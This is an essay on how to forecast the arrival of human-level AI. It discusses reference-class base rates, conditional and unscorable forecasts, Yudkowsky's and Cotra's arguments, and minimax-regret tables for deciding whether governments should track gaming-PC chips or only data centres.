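Suppose all you know is that people have gone T years without finding the software. A simple rule for this situation gives an even chance that it will take at least another T years. More generally, the chance of finding it within the next t years is t/(T + t). This is the chance for the next 30 years, starting in 2026:

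| When the clock starts | Years without success | Chance in the next 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Humans emerged (at least 50,000 years ago) | 50,000 | 0.06% |
| AI became a research field (1956) | 70 | 30% |

The rule and the question are the same in both rows, but one answer is 500 times the other. The first clock comes from Yudkowsky, who used it to show that an estimate can look very modest and still be absurd.

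The second class is clearly better, because for nearly all of the 50,000 years nobody had a computer or was trying to build an AI. But once we start choosing classes by what makes success likely, we could also start counting in 2012, when deep learning took off. That gives 30/44, or 68%. Somebody has to judge whether the work before 2012 was an attempt at the same thing, because the rule doesn't determine this. An author who gives a base rate should say which class she used and what the next most plausible one would have given.

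Past forecasts of strong AI are another possible class, but people who agree on the class can still disagree about which forecasts to count. Yudkowsky cites a law attributed to the writer Charles Platt, that forecasters always put strong AI 30 years in the future. Cotra's date was about 30 years away, so Yudkowsky thought it deserved the same suspicion as the others. Matthew Barnett, a commenter, fitted a line to a collection of such forecasts and found that it didn't match Platt's law well. When he left out every date after 2100, the fit improved and the median was 25 years ahead.

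Karnofsky also disputes that this class has a bad record. His own median for transformative AI was about 2060. If that is right, a 1988 forecast of 2010 to 2020 was impressively close for a technology that nobody knew how to build, and much better than the common view that it was nowhere in sight. But his defence depends on the date he is trying to justify, because these forecasts look good only if AI arrives reasonably soon.

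### Forecasts that nobody can score

Suppose an author gives an 80% chance that a human-level AI will run on 10¹⁵ FLOP/s by 2040, and governments then ban the research in 2032. If there is no such AI in 2040, her critics will say she was wrong, and she will say she was assuming that nobody would interfere. Neither side can prove its case, because she never said whether her forecast depended on that assumption. A war that destroyed the chip factories would cause the same argument.

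A forecaster might give a system an 80% chance of success if it is not banned and a 10% chance if it is. If she thinks a ban has a 30% chance of happening, her overall probability of success is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 10% = 59%. A reader who takes the 80% as unconditional overestimates her probability of success by 21 percentage points.

Cotra stated her main conditions. Her model assumes that algorithmic progress, spending and prices continue on a business-as-usual path, so a ban would void the forecast without making it wrong. Voiding a forecast is fair only if the forecaster can't decide afterwards which events count. Suppose she makes ten claims at 80%, and six come true. If she later excludes two of the four failures because of unusual circumstances, her record becomes six out of eight, or 75%, and she looks well calibrated.

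Definitions can change without anyone announcing it. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, written after GPT-4's release, Alexander said that GPT-4 "sort of qualifies as an AGI". In 2026 he wrote that AGI had not yet been invented, although AI systems had become far more capable. Someone who had forecast AGI by 2025 could cite the first statement to claim success, and a critic could cite the second to dispute it. Naming a test or a judge in advance would prevent this, though the test may turn out to be easier than its author expected.

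Yudkowsky says anyone whose model is good enough to predict a year like 2050 should also be able to make bold predictions about the next few years. His imaginary opponents reply that a forecaster who gives a wide distribution claims much less than one who gives a precise date, and so doesn't need this kind of foresight. They are right about what the forecaster needs to know, but near-term predictions would still help readers, who could check them long before 2050.

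He himself predicted, for example, that a brain-sized version of the exact GPT architecture, trained with the methods of the time, would behave like GPT-4 but not much better. AI systems have since gone well past GPT-4, which counts against him. But developers also changed how they train the models and let them work for longer on each question, so he could say that nobody ran the test he described. His general lesson, that more compute wouldn't be enough, is not limited to a particular architecture or training method and is harder to score.

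An early prediction should be able to change someone's mind about how much compute human-level AI requires, just as a crux should in the debate about AI risk. Suppose an author gives a 50% chance that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough. She picks a difficult engineering exam and asks whether any system running on a tenth of that compute will pass it by the end of 2028. If she thinks a pass is 70% likely when 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough and 40% likely when it isn't, a pass would raise her 50% to 64% and a failure would lower it to 33%.

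### Deciding without probabilities

Some people think an author shouldn't give a probability when so much is unknown. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished *risk*, where we can calculate the odds or count past cases, from *uncertainty*, where the situation is too unusual for either. An insurer can estimate the chance of a fire from records of thousands of fires, but a forecaster has no such records for human-level AI. Readers who see only a number like 40% could miss this difference.

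Robert Lempert and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation developed this into a way of making policy under *deep uncertainty*, when people don't know, or can't agree on, how actions lead to results, how likely the inputs are, or how to value the outcomes. They test policies against many possible futures, look for the conditions in which each one fails, and prefer a policy that does reasonably well in most of those futures, so nobody has to agree on a forecast first.

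A table of *regrets* can help with such choices. A policy's regret is how much worse it does than the best available policy would have done in the same future. Suppose a government wants to know who could run a human-level AI. It can track every powerful chip, including those in gaming PCs, or only the chips in data centres. A human-level AI might need 10¹⁴ FLOP/s (about one RTX 4090), 10¹⁷ (about 1,200 of them) or 10²⁰ (about 1.2 million). The table below shows invented payoffs, with regrets in brackets.

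| Policy | 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track every powerful chip | 60 (0) | 50 (20) | 30 (20) | 20 |
| Track data centres only | 0 (60) | 70 (0) | 50 (0) | 60 |

A government that wants to minimize its largest possible regret will track every chip. It can decide this without probabilities, which seems to support the people who want to withhold them.

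Let p be the probability that 10¹⁴ is the true figure. Tracking every chip has an expected regret of 20 × (1 − p), and tracking only data centres has one of 60 × p. These are equal when p = 25%, so tracking every chip is better on average only if p is higher than that. A government that follows the table would track every chip even if p were one in a thousand, when the expected regrets are about 20 and 0.06. It would be acting as if p were at least 25%.

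Yudkowsky thinks naming years harms people, and he fears that any probabilities he put into words would be worse than his intuitions. But he accepts that his behaviour gives more weight to some futures than to others, and that it seems to imply a median well before 2050.

Adding an option that the government would reject can also change which policy it chooses under the regret rule. Suppose somebody proposes a third policy, no new rules, with payoffs of −40, 20 and 100. It would be a disaster if a gaming PC is enough, and its largest regret is 100, so the government rejects it. But its high payoff at 10²⁰ raises the regret of the other two policies there. The largest regret for tracking every chip rises from 20 to 70, while for data centres it stays at 60, so the government now prefers to track only data centres. With probabilities, the comparison between the first two policies would still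 depend on whether p is above 25%.

A better defence of Lempert's approach than this rule is that it encourages people to look for policies not already on the list. Suppose the no-rules option is dropped and a new one is added, in which the government records sales of powerful cards now and imposes stricter controls only if a small system passes a warning test. If the payoffs were 45, 65 and 45, the regrets would be 15, 5 and 5, and this policy would have the lowest expected regret for any p between 10% and 50%. People who would never agree on a single number could agree that p lies in that range and adopt the policy. Byrnes, at 75%, would still want to track every card.

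In the two-policy table, a reader only needs to know whether the chance of 10¹⁴ is above 25%. An author who distrusts her own numbers can therefore say "almost certainly above" or "I can't tell" without claiming to know whether it is 40% or 45%. She could also give a range of probabilities, and readers could check whether it includes 25%.

### Ignorance doesn't favour either side

Alexander coined the term *Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* for the argument that, because we have no idea what will happen, everything will be fine. He was replying to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had described the future of AI as radically uncertain. Alexander says people had argued the same way for years about when AI would arrive, assuming it wouldn't be soon because they had no idea when it would come. In 2026 he made the same complaint about critics of Cotra's forecast, who found real faults in the model and concluded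 that they had nothing to worry about, though the faults could just as well have meant that AI would come sooner.

Yudkowsky's essay contains a more sophisticated version, in which a character called Humbali argues that someone who might be wrong should spread his probability over more years, which moves his median later. Yudkowsky responds with a much more spread-out distribution, whose median is 50,000 years away. By the rule used above for the reference classes, it gives only a 2% chance of AGI in the next 1,000 years, which Humbali has to admit is overconfident. Spreading probability over more years also means being more confident that AGI won't arrive in the next few, so no distribution is humble in every respect.

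Karnofsky openly adjusts his forecast slightly towards later dates because he thinks the burden of proof is on whoever predicts something extraordinary. He does this even though he found the arguments that Cotra's dates were too late stronger than the arguments that they were too early. The adjustment is sensible for avoiding exaggerated claims, but a reader who has to be ready when AI arrives should remove it, because an estimate that is too late is more dangerous for her than one that is too early.

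It is also a fallacy to ignore gaming PCs because nobody knows how much compute a human-level AI needs. Someone with no idea might spread his probability evenly over the powers of ten from 10¹² to 10²². That gives a 20% chance that 10¹⁴ is enough, which is too high to ignore. If he spread it from 10¹⁰ to 10²⁰ instead, the chance would be 40%. The government should change its policy if the chance reaches 25%, which is between these two figures, so it can't decide what to do from his ignorance alone.

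Some people make the opposite error and treat ignorance as support for the alarming answer. They argue that the government must act as though a human-level AI on a gaming PC is coming, since nobody can rule it out, but nobody can rule out a requirement of 10²⁰ either. Yudkowsky complains that people wrongly attribute a similar argument to him, that we must take even a tiny risk from AGI seriously.

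A small probability sometimes justifies an expensive precaution. If tracking only data centres had a regret of 6,000 instead of 60 when a gaming PC is enough, the policy should change at a probability of 20/6,020, or about 0.3%. Somebody who gave 10¹⁴ a 1% chance should then support tracking every chip, because 1% of a very large loss is more than the cost of the precaution. He could make that argument only because he was willing to state a probability.
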